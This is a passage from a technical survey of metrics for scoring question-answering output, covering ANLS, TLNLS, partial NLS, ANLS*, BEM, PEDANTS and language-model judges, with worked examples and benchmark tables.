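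The 0.5 cut-off has had little testing. Nourbakhsh and colleagues point out that the 2019 paper did not validate it. In their own small study, annotators compared 100 model answers with the most similar stretch of the document and decided whether each answer referred to that stretch. A cut-off of 0.3 worked best, identifying the mismatches with an F1 of 0.94. This cut-off is for finding an answer on a page and doesn't carry over to marking, because an answer can refer to a particular stretch of text and still be wrong.

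### Models that seldom misread

ANLS dates from a time when reading the text was a large part of the problem, which is no longer true for clean scans. *DocIntent* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports ANLS scores on DocVQA of 95.3 for Qwen3.5-9B and 95.6 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, on a scale of 0 to 100. The best baseline in 2020 scored 66.5.

WildDoc, a 2025 benchmark, uses harder images, photographs of documents with blur, shadows, folds and rotation. Its WildDocVQA part uses ANLS. Each question comes with four photographs taken under different conditions, and the consistency column gives the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly for all four.

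| Model, WildDocVQA | ANLS | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 92.8 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.5 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 37.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.4 | 38.4 |

The question is the same for all four photographs, so a model that succeeds on one and fails on another probably could not read the text in the one it failed. Huang's team also let GPT-5.2 call tools that sharpen, flatten or rotate the picture before it answered, and its ANLS rose from 66.1 to 76.7. Reading errors on bad photographs were therefore still common for models in use in 2026, though newer versions of some have appeared since.

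This supports having a metric that tolerates reading errors, but the errors have probably changed. OCR software that misreads a digit may return "1z", which a person would recognise as a mistake. A language model is more likely to write another plausible number, such as "17". ANLS gives "up to 17 milligrams" and "up to 1z milligrams" the same score of 0.95, although only "17" could mislead a reader.

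ANLS is harder to justify on clean pages. When a model reads almost everything correctly, its remaining mistakes are more often choosing the wrong text or writing the right answer differently, and ANLS handles both badly. Exact match is safer for numbers, where one wrong digit can change the answer completely. IIIT Hyderabad's *Competition Task*, which describes a contest on business documents, recommends plain accuracy because most of the expected answers are single numbers.

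## Variants for single words, embedded answers and lists

ANLS addresses a weakness of edit distance by setting low similarity scores to zero. Other variants compare different text, such as single words or the part of a long response most similar to the reference. Each one prevents a particular kind of correct answer from being marked wrong, but usually causes some additional wrong answers to be marked correct.

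### Matching word by word

Hebrew attaches prepositions, the article and some possessives to the noun, so token F1 gives no credit for *byt* ("house") against *bbyt* ("in the house").

A program could split each Hebrew word into its parts first, but many written forms can be split in more than one way, and only the context shows which is right. The scorer would then depend on a second model and inherit its mistakes. Cohen and colleagues wanted a rule that needs no knowledge of the language, and proposed token-level normalised Levenshtein similarity (TLNLS):

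TLNLS = (1 / max(r, c)) × sum over the reference words of the best NLS with any candidate word

Here r and c are the numbers of words in the reference and the candidate. One question in their benchmark, HeQ, asks where a programme will be broadcast. The reference is "on Kan 11" (Kan 11 is a television channel), which is two words in Hebrew, *bkan 11*. Suppose the candidate is "Kan 11", which is *kan 11* in Hebrew.

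1. The reference word *bkan* is one deletion away from *kan* and has four letters, so their NLS is 0.75. Its NLS with "11" is 0. The best score is 0.75.
2. The reference word "11" scores 0 with *kan* and 1 with "11". The best score is 1.
3. The sum is 1.75 and both answers have two words, so TLNLS is 1.75 / 2 = 0.875.

Exact match gives this candidate 0 and token F1 gives it 0.5.

TLNLS lets two reference words match the same candidate word, so "Duran" scores 1 against the reference "Duran Duran", while "Duran Duran" scores 0.5 against the reference "Duran". Extra words lower the score more than under F1, because TLNLS divides by the length of the longer answer and F1 by the average of the two lengths. "The country is Sweden" scores 0.33 against "Sweden", compared with 0.50 for F1. Cohen's team wanted the metric to give similar scores to different spans with the same meaning, such as "king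 David" and "David". But "king" has an NLS of 0 with "David", so the pair scores 0.5, below its F1 of 0.67.

TLNLS also does not distinguish harmless prefixes from important ones. *Lbyt* ("to a house") and *mbyt* ("from a house") differ in one letter out of four, so they score 0.75, the same as "house" against "in the house".

### How good is the evidence for TLNLS?

HeQ has 30,147 questions on Hebrew Wikipedia articles and technology news. Cohen's team tested TLNLS on accepted answers, which should score high, and 100 wrong answers, which should score low. Whole-answer edit similarity did worse than F1 on the same test.

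| Pairs | Token F1 | NLS, whole answer | TLNLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers to the same question | 0.576 | 0.389 | 0.727 |
| Wrong answer and reference | 0.019 | 0.233 | 0.093 |
| Difference | 0.557 | 0.156 | 0.634 |

TLNLS was best at separating right answers from wrong ones, even though every wrong answer the team picked had an F1 below 0.1, which favours F1. Edit similarity on whole answers was worst.

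The same choice probably makes TLNLS look better than it is, too. Wrong answers that share words with the reference, such as the right month with the wrong year, had little chance of entering the sample. TLNLS gives credit for every shared word, so it would probably average more than 0.093 on a random sample of wrong answers. The averages also don't show how many individual pairs a pass mark would classify correctly.

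Four more examples, including "the museum" against "museum" (TLNLS 0.875) and "our house" against "house" (TLNLS 0.5), have an F1 of 0 although the answers are valid. They came from the accepted answers on which the two metrics differed most, so they could show that F1 is too strict but not that TLNLS is too generous.

"1921" would score 0.5 against "1948" under TLNLS, so when digits make up more than half of either answer, the metric falls back to F1, which gives this pair 0. This rule makes the penalty for a wrong year depend on the length of the month's name. "15 May 1921" against "15 May 1948" is mostly digits and gets an F1 of 0.67. "15 September 1921" against "15 September 1948" is mostly letters and gets a TLNLS of 0.83.

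On the HeQ leaderboard, TLNLS raised every score but left the order alone. The models date from 2023 or earlier:

| Model | Exact match | Token F1 | TLNLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT (multilingual) | 62.70 | 71.42 | 78.20 |
| AlephBERT (Hebrew) | 57.91 | 67.66 | 76.07 |
| AlephBERTGimel (Hebrew) | 57.12 | 67.37 | 75.30 |
| mBERT, trained on an older Hebrew dataset | 36.77 | 51.08 | 59.20 |
| ChatGPT | 9.38 | 32.19 | 37.91 |

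Surprisingly, the multilingual mBERT beat the Hebrew models on all three metrics, but the size of its lead varied. It led AlephBERT by 4.8 points on exact match, 3.8 on F1 and 2.1 on TLNLS. Some of the lead therefore came from choosing the same prefixes and boundaries as the annotators.

ChatGPT gained the least. Cohen's team reports that it often picked the wrong text, and that its spans had the wrong boundaries even when they contained the right answer. TLNLS reduces the penalty for an extra prefix but not for extra words, so it can do little about the wrong boundaries.

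### Answers inside a longer response

Partial NLS handles stray words by comparing the reference with the most similar stretch of the response and ignoring the rest. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *MMR*, a benchmark that tests how well models read text in images, because language models tend to surround an answer with explanation. *Exploring the Capabilities of Large Multimodal Models on Dense Text* (2024) describes the same difficulty with ANLS.

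The calculation fills the same kind of table as ordinary edit distance, with two changes. The top row contains only zeros, so a match can start anywhere in the response without paying for the characters before it. The result is the smallest value in the bottom row, so the match can also end anywhere. For the reference "1948" and the response "in 1943", the table looks like this:

| | – | i | n | (space) | 1 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
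|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest value in the bottom row is 1, which is the cost of turning "1943" into "1948". The program then divides by the length of the aligned stretch, counting any gaps in the alignment:

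partial NLS = 1 − distance / length of the aligned stretch

This gives 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Ordinary NLS also counts "in" and the space as edits, and gives 1 − 4/7 = 0.43, which ANLS reduces to 0. Partial NLS removes the penalty for extra words, which was all that kept the wrong year from getting credit here.

The final formula in *MMR* is m / (m + length of the stretch). If m is the length of the reference, as it is elsewhere in the definition, a perfect match scores only 0.5. The accompanying text describes a score from 0 to 1, so this report's formula above follows the text. *VisR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of questions about long documents in 16 languages, describes the method with the stretch taken from the reference instead of the response. A program written from that description would give the response "rain" full marks against the reference "infrequent rain", and would again penalise long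 responses.

An earlier metric, AccANLS, also ignores surrounding text, but only when the response contains the exact reference. It would therefore ignore the extra words in "The sign says Guinness" but not in "The sign says Guinnoss". Partial NLS gives the second response 0.875 against the reference "Guinness", the same score as "Guinnoss" alone.

Chen and colleagues turn the score into a pass or fail with a threshold of 0.9. If the reference has fewer than nine characters, a single error brings the score below 0.9, so the response passes only if it contains the reference exactly, as in the containment test.

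Partial NLS shares that test's main weakness. When a response names several options, its best stretch matches perfectly as long as one of them is right, so "Sweden or Norway" scores 1 against "Sweden". Turski, Chiliński and Borchmann (2025), in *Unchecked and Overlooked*, tested models on forms with tick boxes and found that they sometimes listed every available option. Asked which types of product would benefit from some reported information, GPT-4o and Gemini named all four types on the form. Partial NLS would score that response 1 whichever single box was ticked.

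*VisR-Bench* reports partial NLS next to the verdicts of a language-model judge, GPT, which marks each answer right or wrong:

| Model | Judge, English | Partial NLS, English | Judge, 15 other languages | Partial NLS, 15 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given all pages | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| InternVL2-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
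| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Paligemma2-3B | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Partial NLS and the judge differ most on InternVL2-4B. In English, it scores higher than GPT-4o on partial NLS but lower with the judge. In the other languages, it scores well above Phi-4-multimodal on partial NLS but slightly below it with the judge. On Danish questions, it scores 0.52 on partial NLS and 0.15 with the judge.

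Wrong answers that share characters with the reference probably explain much of this gap. The wrong Hebrew answers averaged 0.233 on ordinary NLS, and searching a long response for the best-matching stretch can only find more shared characters. The judge may also have been too strict with some answers, and without human grades there is no way to tell how much each cause contributes.

### Lists

Some questions ask for several items, such as the states without a certain law. The usual rule, which takes the best score over the references, would give full marks for matching any one of them. Lists need a rule that requires all the items and accepts them in any order.

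The standard solution matches the items one to one. The program computes the NLS of every reference item with every candidate item, then chooses the pairing with the highest total, using each item at most once. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently. *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation* (2023), which introduced the DUDE benchmark, takes this use of the algorithm from a 2021 paper by Tito, Karatzas and Valveny.

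A simpler program that pairs each item with the first good match it finds can give too low a score. Suppose the reference list is "June, July" and the candidate list is "Jule, June". "Jule" is one letter away from both months, so its NLS with each is 0.75. If the program pairs it with "June", the candidate's correct "June" is left to pair with "July", for an NLS of 0.5 and a total of 1.25. The best pairing matches "Jule" with "July" and "June" with "June", for a total of 1.75. Dividing these totals by two items gives scores of 0.63 and 0.88.

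In TLNLS, a single "Duran" can match both words of "Duran Duran". One-to-one matching also prevents this, because each candidate item can count only once.

### Questions without an answer

DUDE has 41,541 questions on 5,019 documents, most with several pages. About 7% of the questions ask for a list, and about 13% have no answer in the document. For questions with no answer, *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation* redefines the edit distance as 0 if the system returns nothing and 1 if it returns anything. As in SQuAD 2.0, the aim is to give full marks for abstaining and none for an invented answer.

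The published formula does not achieve this for all questions. It reads:

NLS = (1 − distance) / max(1, length of reference, length of candidate)

The formula (1 − distance) / length works for unanswerable questions, where an invented answer has a distance of 1 and so scores 0. It fails for ordinary questions, because two identical six-letter words score only 1/6. The usual formula, 1 − distance / length, works for ordinary questions but would give an invented twelve-character answer to an unanswerable question a score of 1 − 1/12, or 0.92. A working program therefore has to treat unanswerable questions as a separate case.

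Human scores on DUDE are low. Annotators with doctorates in linguistics reached only 74.76 out of 100 overall, 83.33 on unanswerable questions and 67.74 on lists. Much of the shortfall came from format:

| One answer | Other answer | ANLS score |
|---|---|---|
| Eagle | an eagle | 0.63 |
| 62% | 62 | 0.67 |
| 1958-04-29 | 4-29-58 | 0 |
| Clemson University, Clemson South Carolina | Clemson University | 0 |

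SQuAD's normalisation would have turned the first two pairs into exact matches. On a question about a chart, the reference was "75%", and the human answer "75" scored 0.67, the same as the models' wrong answers "76%" and "45%".

Scoring lists separately revealed a weakness that the average did not show. The best model that the DUDE team trained, a version of T5 with information about page layout, scored 48.14 on the questions with detailed annotations but only 5.43 on those that asked for a list. GPT-3, shown one document with four solved questions, scored 40.01 on lists.

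### One formula for lists and records

Systems that read invoices or forms often return a record, a set of named fields with their values, and some of the values may themselves be lists. ANLS*, by Peer and colleagues, scores all of these with one recursive rule:

ANLS* = score / size

The program works down through both structures and adds up the score and the size as it goes:

| Reference and candidate | Score | Size |
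|---|---|---|
| Two strings | NLS, or 0 if it is below 0.5 | 1 |
| Both without an answer | 1 | 1 |
| Several alternative references | score of the best alternative | size of the best alternative |
| Two lists | sum over the matched pairs | sum over the matched pairs, plus every unmatched item on either side |
| Two records | sum over the shared fields | sum over the shared fields, plus every field that only one side has |
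| Different types | 0 | the larger of the two sizes |

If the reference is the list "Hello", "World" and the candidate is a list with only "Hello", the matched pair adds 1 to both the score and the size. The missing "World" adds 1 to the size only, so the result is 1/2 = 0.5.

Suppose the reference is a record with fields a = "Hello" and b = "World", and the candidate has both right but adds an invented field c = "Great". The two correct fields add 2 to both the score and the size. The invented field adds 1 to the size only, so the result is 2/3 ≈ 0.67.

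For a simple list of strings, the rule divides the total similarity by the number of items in the longer list, the same divisor as in TLNLS. A model that lists all four options when only one is ticked therefore scores 1/4, whereas partial NLS would give it 1.

Because of the same divisor, some wrong guesses don't lower the score. If the candidate list is "Hello", "Mars" and the reference list is "Hello", "World", the matching step pairs "Mars" with "World". That pair scores 0 but has a size of 1, so the result is 1/2, the same as if the model had left out the second item. Similarly, a wrong value in the right field of a record scores the same as a missing field. Peer and colleagues acknowledge this for single answers, where "Last Week" and no answer both score 0 against "Yesterday". Filling a gap with a guess therefore never lowers the score and sometimes raises it. Guesses lower the score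 only when they add extra items or fields, or answer unanswerable questions.

Putting a value under the wrong field name lowers the score more than leaving it out. If the candidate has "World" under c instead of b, the size includes both the missing field and the invented one, and the score is 1/3.

Every individual value has the same weight, however deeply it is nested. Peer and colleagues give the example of a record with one plain field and a list of four letters. If the candidate omits one letter, four of the five values are right, so the score is 0.8. An invoice with 19 items and a total has 20 values, so a missing or completely wrong total lowers the score by only 0.05, even if the total matters most.

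ANLS* keeps the faults of ANLS because the lowest level of its rule is still NLS with a cut-off. Peer and colleagues list several results that they admit may seem counter-intuitive. "0.199999999" scores 0 against "0.2", since its NLS of 0.18 is below the cut-off. They list a score of 0.58 for "31.Dec 2023" against "31.12.2023", which is the same date, but the strings as printed score 1 − 4/11, or 0.64. Adding a space after the first full stop of the candidate would make it twelve characters long and the distance 5, which gives 0.58.

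ANLS* can score an incomplete answer higher if it ignores the list format. If the reference is the list "Hello", "World", the plain string "Hello" scores 1.0, but a list containing only "Hello" scores 0.5. Older datasets store alternative references as lists, so ANLS* accepts a match with any one item when the reference is a list and the candidate is a single string. This keeps scores on those datasets unchanged, but on a question that asks for a list, a system gets full marks for giving one item as a plain string.

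Turski and colleagues use ANLS* for their 579 questions about tick boxes and instruct the models to answer with a list even when there is only one item. This closes the loophole for models that follow the instruction. Their human annotators scored 97.5, compared with 74.76 for humans on DUDE. Half of the questions have yes-or-no answers and most of the others need only a label copied from the form, which leaves little room for differences in format.

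## Scoring by meaning: trained matchers and language-model judges

One question in NarrativeQA, a dataset about the plots of books and films, asks who comes to pick up a package. The references are "drug dealers" and "the drug dealer", and a system answered "two men". The plot summary explains that the two men are drug dealers, and human raters gave the answer 5 out of 5. Token F1 gives it 0 because it shares no word with either reference, and its spelling is also very different from theirs. To credit such an answer, a metric has to compare meanings. Researchers have tried comparing word vectors, training small classifiers on human judgments and asking a large language model to judge the answer.

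### BERTScore: comparing word vectors

BERT, a language model from 2018, turns each word of a text into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its neighbours. Words that people use in similar ways tend to get similar vectors. BERTScore, a metric designed for translation, uses them as follows:

1. It runs the candidate and the reference through BERT separately.
2. It computes the cosine similarity of every candidate word with every reference word, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.
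3. It matches the words by similarity. The matches of the candidate words give a precision and those of the reference words a recall, with rare words counting for more.
4. It combines precision and recall into an F1 score.

BERTScore works like token F1, but it measures how similar words are instead of counting identical ones. In the 2019 study that tested F1 on ROPES, Chen and colleagues also compared BERTScore with older metrics. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with human ratings on three datasets, including SemEval, a set of questions about everyday situations.

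| Metric | NarrativeQA | SemEval | ROPES |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.752 | 0.642 | – |
| ROUGE-L | 0.707 | 0.570 | – |
| BLEU-1 | 0.617 | 0.443 | – |
| Token F1 | – | – | 0.591 |
| BERTScore | 0.733 | 0.406 | 0.448 |
| BERTScore with passage and question | 0.741 | 0.415 | 0.434 |

METEOR matches words that are identical, share a stem or are synonyms. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of shared words in the same order, and BLEU-1 measures word precision. BERTScore did worse than the best older metric on every dataset, although it beat ROUGE-L and BLEU-1 on NarrativeQA. Giving BERT the passage and question along with the answer helped slightly on two datasets, but the gains were not statistically significant.

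Vector-based metrics can accept wrong answers partly because words with different meanings can have similar vectors. "Left" and "right" occur in much the same sentences, as do "king" and "queen". *PEDANTS* lists both pairs among the wrong answers that these metrics often accept. The problem is worst for short answers, which have few other words to show the difference.

A similarity score also needs a cut-off to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and the best cut-off varies. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) compared automatic scoring methods with human verdicts on answers from small language models. On one model's answers to TriviaQA, ROUGE-L did about as well as two language-model judges with a cut-off of 0.1, but ranked in the middle of the methods with a cut-off of 0.3. Vector-based metrics were also among the better methods at some cut-offs.

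### BEM: a classifier trained on human ratings

Bulian and colleagues trained a matcher called BERT matching (BEM), a small version of BERT, on 9,090 pairs from their answer-equivalence ratings. The ratings record whether people consider a candidate at least as good as the reference. They expected this to work because checking an answer against a known correct one is easier than answering the question.

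They tried three sets of inputs and measured how often the matcher agreed with the raters on answers from XLNet, one of the systems in their study:

| Input | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|
| Candidate and reference | 89.27% |
| Candidate, reference and question | 90.70% |
| Candidate, reference, question and passage | 89.53% |

Giving the matcher the question helps when the verdict depends on it, as with "secondary school" for "secondary school teachers". Adding the passage made the matcher slightly worse. Bulian's team suggests that too few training pairs depend on the passage, that those pairs are hard even for people, and that most of the passage is irrelevant. The final version of BEM therefore uses the question but not the passage.

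On the test pairs, BEM agreed with the raters more often than any other metric:

| Metric | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.69% |
| BERTScore | 70.27% |
| Token F1, cut-off 0.5 | 75.95% |
| LERC | 80.74% |
| Token F1, tuned cut-off | 82.93% |
| BEM | 89.66% |

LERC is an earlier metric trained on human ratings of generated answers. Exact match rejects every pair in this set. Tuning the cut-off closes about half the gap between token F1 and BEM, but raises BERTScore only to 70.87%. A version of BEM that treats the candidate and the reference alike drops to 84.56%, which supports defining equivalence in one direction only.

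BEM's agreement with the raters also varied less across systems. It stayed between 88.83% and 90.70%, while F1's fell from 79.26% on answers from BiDAF, the oldest system, to 74.64% on answers from Luke, the newest. BEM's estimates of overall accuracy on SQuAD were within 1.4 points of the human figures for all three systems.

Comparing two close systems is harder. Human judges found Luke and XLNet almost equal, but BEM puts Luke 1.03 points ahead. BEM exaggerates the difference slightly more than token F1 does, even though it judges individual answers much better.

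### Answers with too much detail

Bulian and colleagues also tried BEM on Natural Questions, where the system had to find its own passages. They checked 300 answers that did not match a reference and agreed with BEM on 87% of them. But this system, too, copied its answers from text.

Generative models may add details that no passage supports, such as a middle name or an exact date. In a small experiment, BEM generally accepted these answers. If the reference is "1995" and a model answers "18 March 1995", BEM is likely to accept it whether or not the day is right. Its training answers were all copied from a passage, so it had little chance to learn that extra detail can be invented.

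### PEDANTS: rules from trivia competitions

Trivia competitions have had to decide for decades which answers to accept, often with volunteer judges and contestants who complain about unfairness. PEDANTS, a metric from the University of Maryland, borrows from the rules of National Academic Quiz Tournaments, the television quiz Jeopardy! and a 2020 question answering contest called EfficientQA. To find the relevant rules, its developers read 200 pairs on which BEM and the human raters disagreed. They ended up with seven:

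| Rule | How it applies |
|---|---|
| Aliases | Accept widely known names for the same thing. |
| Numbers | Require exact dates and values unless the question asks for an approximation. |
| Less detail | Accept if the essential information is there. |
| More detail | Accept if the addition contradicts nothing. |
| Meaning | Do not accept an answer just because it shares many words with the reference. |
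| Irrelevant information | Reject irrelevant or inaccurate descriptions. |
| Other answers | Accept a correct answer that is missing from the list. |

The word overlap an answer needs depends on the rule for judging it. "Joseph Biden" scored against "Joe Biden" has an F1 of 0.5 and should pass. "2021" scored against "Jan 20, 2021" has the same F1 but should fail if the question asks when Biden became president.

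PEDANTS applies the rules with three logistic regression classifiers, which add up weighted features to estimate a probability:

1. One classifier predicts the type of question, such as "who" or "when".
2. Another predicts which rule applies.
3. The last one combines both predictions with token F1, precision, recall and the words themselves, and decides whether the answer is correct.

The training data combined Bulian's 9,090 pairs with examples that GPT-4 wrote and labelled. The resulting model is very small and fast. The table gives the cost of scoring 10,000 answers in 2024. Prometheus 2 is an open language model trained to grade text.

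| Metric | Minutes | Disk space | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.05 | none | none |
| PEDANTS | 1 | 5 MB | none |
| BERTScore | 4.95 | 499 MB | none |
| Prometheus 2 | 1,123 | 12 GB | none |
| GPT-4 as judge | 140 | – | $120 |

*PEDANTS* recommends GPT-4 as the most reliable grader and PEDANTS as the next best. In its ranking test, PEDANTS ranked all the models in the same order as people did on four of the six datasets. This comparison probably makes PEDANTS look better than it is, because the people who graded most of the test answers followed the same seven rules as PEDANTS.

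The classifier cannot match "chilly" with "cold" if the words were not in its training data, and in such cases it is little better than token overlap. It also cannot apply the last rule, because it has no factual knowledge and so cannot recognise a correct answer that is missing from the list.

The price advantage has shrunk since 2024. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) puts the cost of a language-model judge at about $0.0008 per answer, or $8 for 10,000.

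They also tested the trained matchers on generated answers sampled from EVOUNA, which contains the answers of five systems, including GPT-4, to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Annotators looked up the facts for 400 answers without seeing the references. In the table, false credit is the average score of wrong answers, false denial is the average amount by which correct answers score below 1, and balanced error is the mean of the two.

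| Grader | False credit | False denial | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.368 |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.274 |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 | 0.241 |
| Language-model judge, yes or no | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |

BEM and PEDANTS rarely deny credit to a correct answer, but they give wrong answers so much credit that containment, which checks whether the answer contains a reference, has a lower balanced error. Both matchers rank answers slightly better than containment does, scoring a randomly chosen correct answer above a wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 83% for containment. A stricter cut-off might therefore reduce their balanced error. The language-model judge does best overall.

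### Setting up a language-model judge

A language-model judge receives a prompt with the question, the reference, the candidate and some grading rules, and returns a verdict. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers from 2020 to 2026 on measuring the uncertainty of language models, and found that 26 of them used such a judge, more than used any other scoring method.

*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) describes a strict version of MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of 1,082 questions about long PDF documents. In the original version, GPT-4o extracted a short answer from each response and a program compared it with the reference. The program marked "1358000" wrong when the reference was "1,358,000", and it could not score six questions because it failed to parse their reference answers.

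In V2, a language model judges each response once. It receives the question, the reference, the expected format and the full response, so no extraction step can go wrong. It returns a yes-or-no verdict and notes whether the system declined to answer. The rules say what to ignore and what to reject:

- Differences in wording, case, units, separators, list order and surrounding text do not matter.
- A different value is wrong, and so is a list with missing or extra items.
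- A response that lists many options is wrong even if one of them is the reference.
- If the reference is "Not answerable", only a clean refusal is right. A refusal followed by a best guess is wrong.

The third rule closes the loophole in containment and partial edit distance.

The judge never sees the document because, according to Zhang, it may fail to read a scanned page or garbled text and then wrongly mark content that is in the document as invented. Without the document, the judge cannot detect a wrong reference, so V2 also corrects the references. One reference gave the change in Amazon's return allowance as 60.3%, although the allowance fell from 156 to 62, a change of −60.3%.

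Zhang made 106 corrections, which changed answers, questions or other details and removed ten questions whose document was missing. Removing a duplicate as well left 1,071 questions. Some corrections dealt with questions about things that are absent. Of the 287 original questions that begin "how many", 14 had the reference answer 0 and 56 had "Not answerable", often for the same kind of question. V2 now also accepts "none" or 0 for 14 questions where the thing named in the question exists but contains none of the items asked about, such as a street photograph without a bicycle. A question about a page beyond the end of the document remains unanswerable.

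V2 scores are not comparable with V1 scores because the scoring rule, some references and the set of questions all changed. The same system scores higher on V2, especially on questions with lists or free text as answers, so a newer model's V2 lead over an old V1 score could come entirely from the version change.

The corrections may also favour some systems. Zhang, who works at the company PageIndex, found the errors by checking questions that one system had answered confidently but got no credit for. Corrections found this way mostly help that system and others that answer similarly. The error rate across all the questions remains unknown.

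Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, use a different design for 270 questions from the original MMLongBench-Doc. Their judge, GPT-5.4-nano with minimal reasoning, returns a yes-or-no verdict, a score from 0 to 1 and a one-sentence reason. The share of "yes" verdicts is the headline result, and the graded score gives partial credit, for example to an incomplete list. Since every question is answerable, a refusal always counts as wrong. These are the results when the models read the source document as page images:

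| Model | Judge | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.814 | 0.238 | 0.123 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.804 | 0.709 | 0.519 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 0.789 | 0.655 | 0.470 |

Grok-4.3 ranks first with the judge and last by far on the other two metrics. Luo and colleagues attribute this to length, since its answers average 254 characters, compared with 34 for gpt-5-mini, although the prompt asked for a short, direct answer. MUDDLE's references come from the original annotations, so they may include some that Zhang found to be wrong.

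The judge in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) can mark a response "not attempted", which separates "I don't know" from a wrong answer. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) takes a majority vote of three judges from different companies. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) reports a judge's verdicts next to two fixed string checks. Its judge accepts both "Chhatrapati Shivaji Maharaj" and "Shivaji Raje Bhosle" as the founder of the Maratha Empire. A string check would accept both only if the reference list included them.

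### Errors that come from the references

A judge that relies on reference answers can score a correct answer too low when the references are incomplete. Feng's team examined 26 answers that EVOUNA's labels mark as wrong but that people found factually correct. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.291 to 0.339. When the judges also had retrieved facts, the averages rose to between 0.645 and 0.780.

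Of 624 answers, a yes-or-no judge given reference answers wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted 5. In most of the wrong rejections, the reference was incomplete. One pilot question, for example, asked for both ends of a river, but the reference gave only one.

Feng and colleagues therefore built FactForm, which accepts an answer that matches a reference and otherwise looks up facts in Wikipedia. It searches using only the question, so the candidate answer cannot influence which facts it finds. The judge then fills in a fixed form, choosing, for example, whether the answer is equivalent to a reference or less precise, and a program converts the choices into a score.

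FactForm's balanced error on the EVOUNA answers was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the yes-or-no judge. The human labels record whether an answer is true, not whether it agrees with the reference, so judges that see only references are at a disadvantage. On answers that EVOUNA marks as correct, the yes-or-no judge had a lower error than FactForm, 0.192 against 0.244. FactForm also costs about four times as much, and its advantage in balanced error disappeared when GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge.

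A judge can also help find gaps in the list of accepted answers. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* reports that many models gave the same valid synonym, which was missing from its list.

### Judging without the reference, or against it

Judging without a reference answer avoids errors in the reference but usually makes the judge worse. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tend to accept wrong answers when they have no reference. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human judgement. A likely reason comes from *No Free Labels* (2025), where judges agreed well with experts only on questions they could answer themselves.

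*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured a judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. Guessing gives 0.5. The judge scored 0.919 when given a reference answer, 0.852 when given background knowledge instead, and 0.645 when given neither. Some of the reference's advantage is mechanical, because a correct answer usually repeats the reference. The paper concludes that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and hurts when it is one of many.

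Even with a reference, a judge may follow its own knowledge instead. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones, such as an unrelated person for the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon. They then asked judges whether candidates agreed with the new reference. The table gives accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was a random answer of the same type:

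| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges most often failed by rejecting a candidate that matched the new reference. When the new reference agreed with the judge's own knowledge, the drop almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the instructions but gave priority to that knowledge.

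Lee and colleagues call this a basic limitation that larger models share, but their table supports a narrower conclusion. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every dataset, and reasoning removed most of Qwen's loss. The weakness may still matter for cheap judges that run with little reasoning, as in *MUDDLE*.

A judge that ignores a wrong reference may grade an answer correctly, but its score no longer measures agreement with the reference. If the judge always follows the references, its scores reproduce their gaps. Correcting the references, as Zhang did, addresses both problems.

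### Strict judges and lenient judges

Judges also differ in how strict they are. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with people on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with the human grading on 88.3% of the answers. Nearly all its errors were correct answers marked wrong, often ones less specific than the reference. It therefore gave GPT-4o a score of 62.1, about 10 points below the human score of 72.0.

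*RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark with 1,543 questions, found that two judges erred in opposite directions. POLLUX was too strict on 37 answers and too lenient on 21, while DeepSeek-R1 was too strict on 11 and too lenient on 36. POLLUX therefore counted 16 too few answers as correct and DeepSeek-R1 counted 25 too many, a difference of 2.7 percentage points between their scores.

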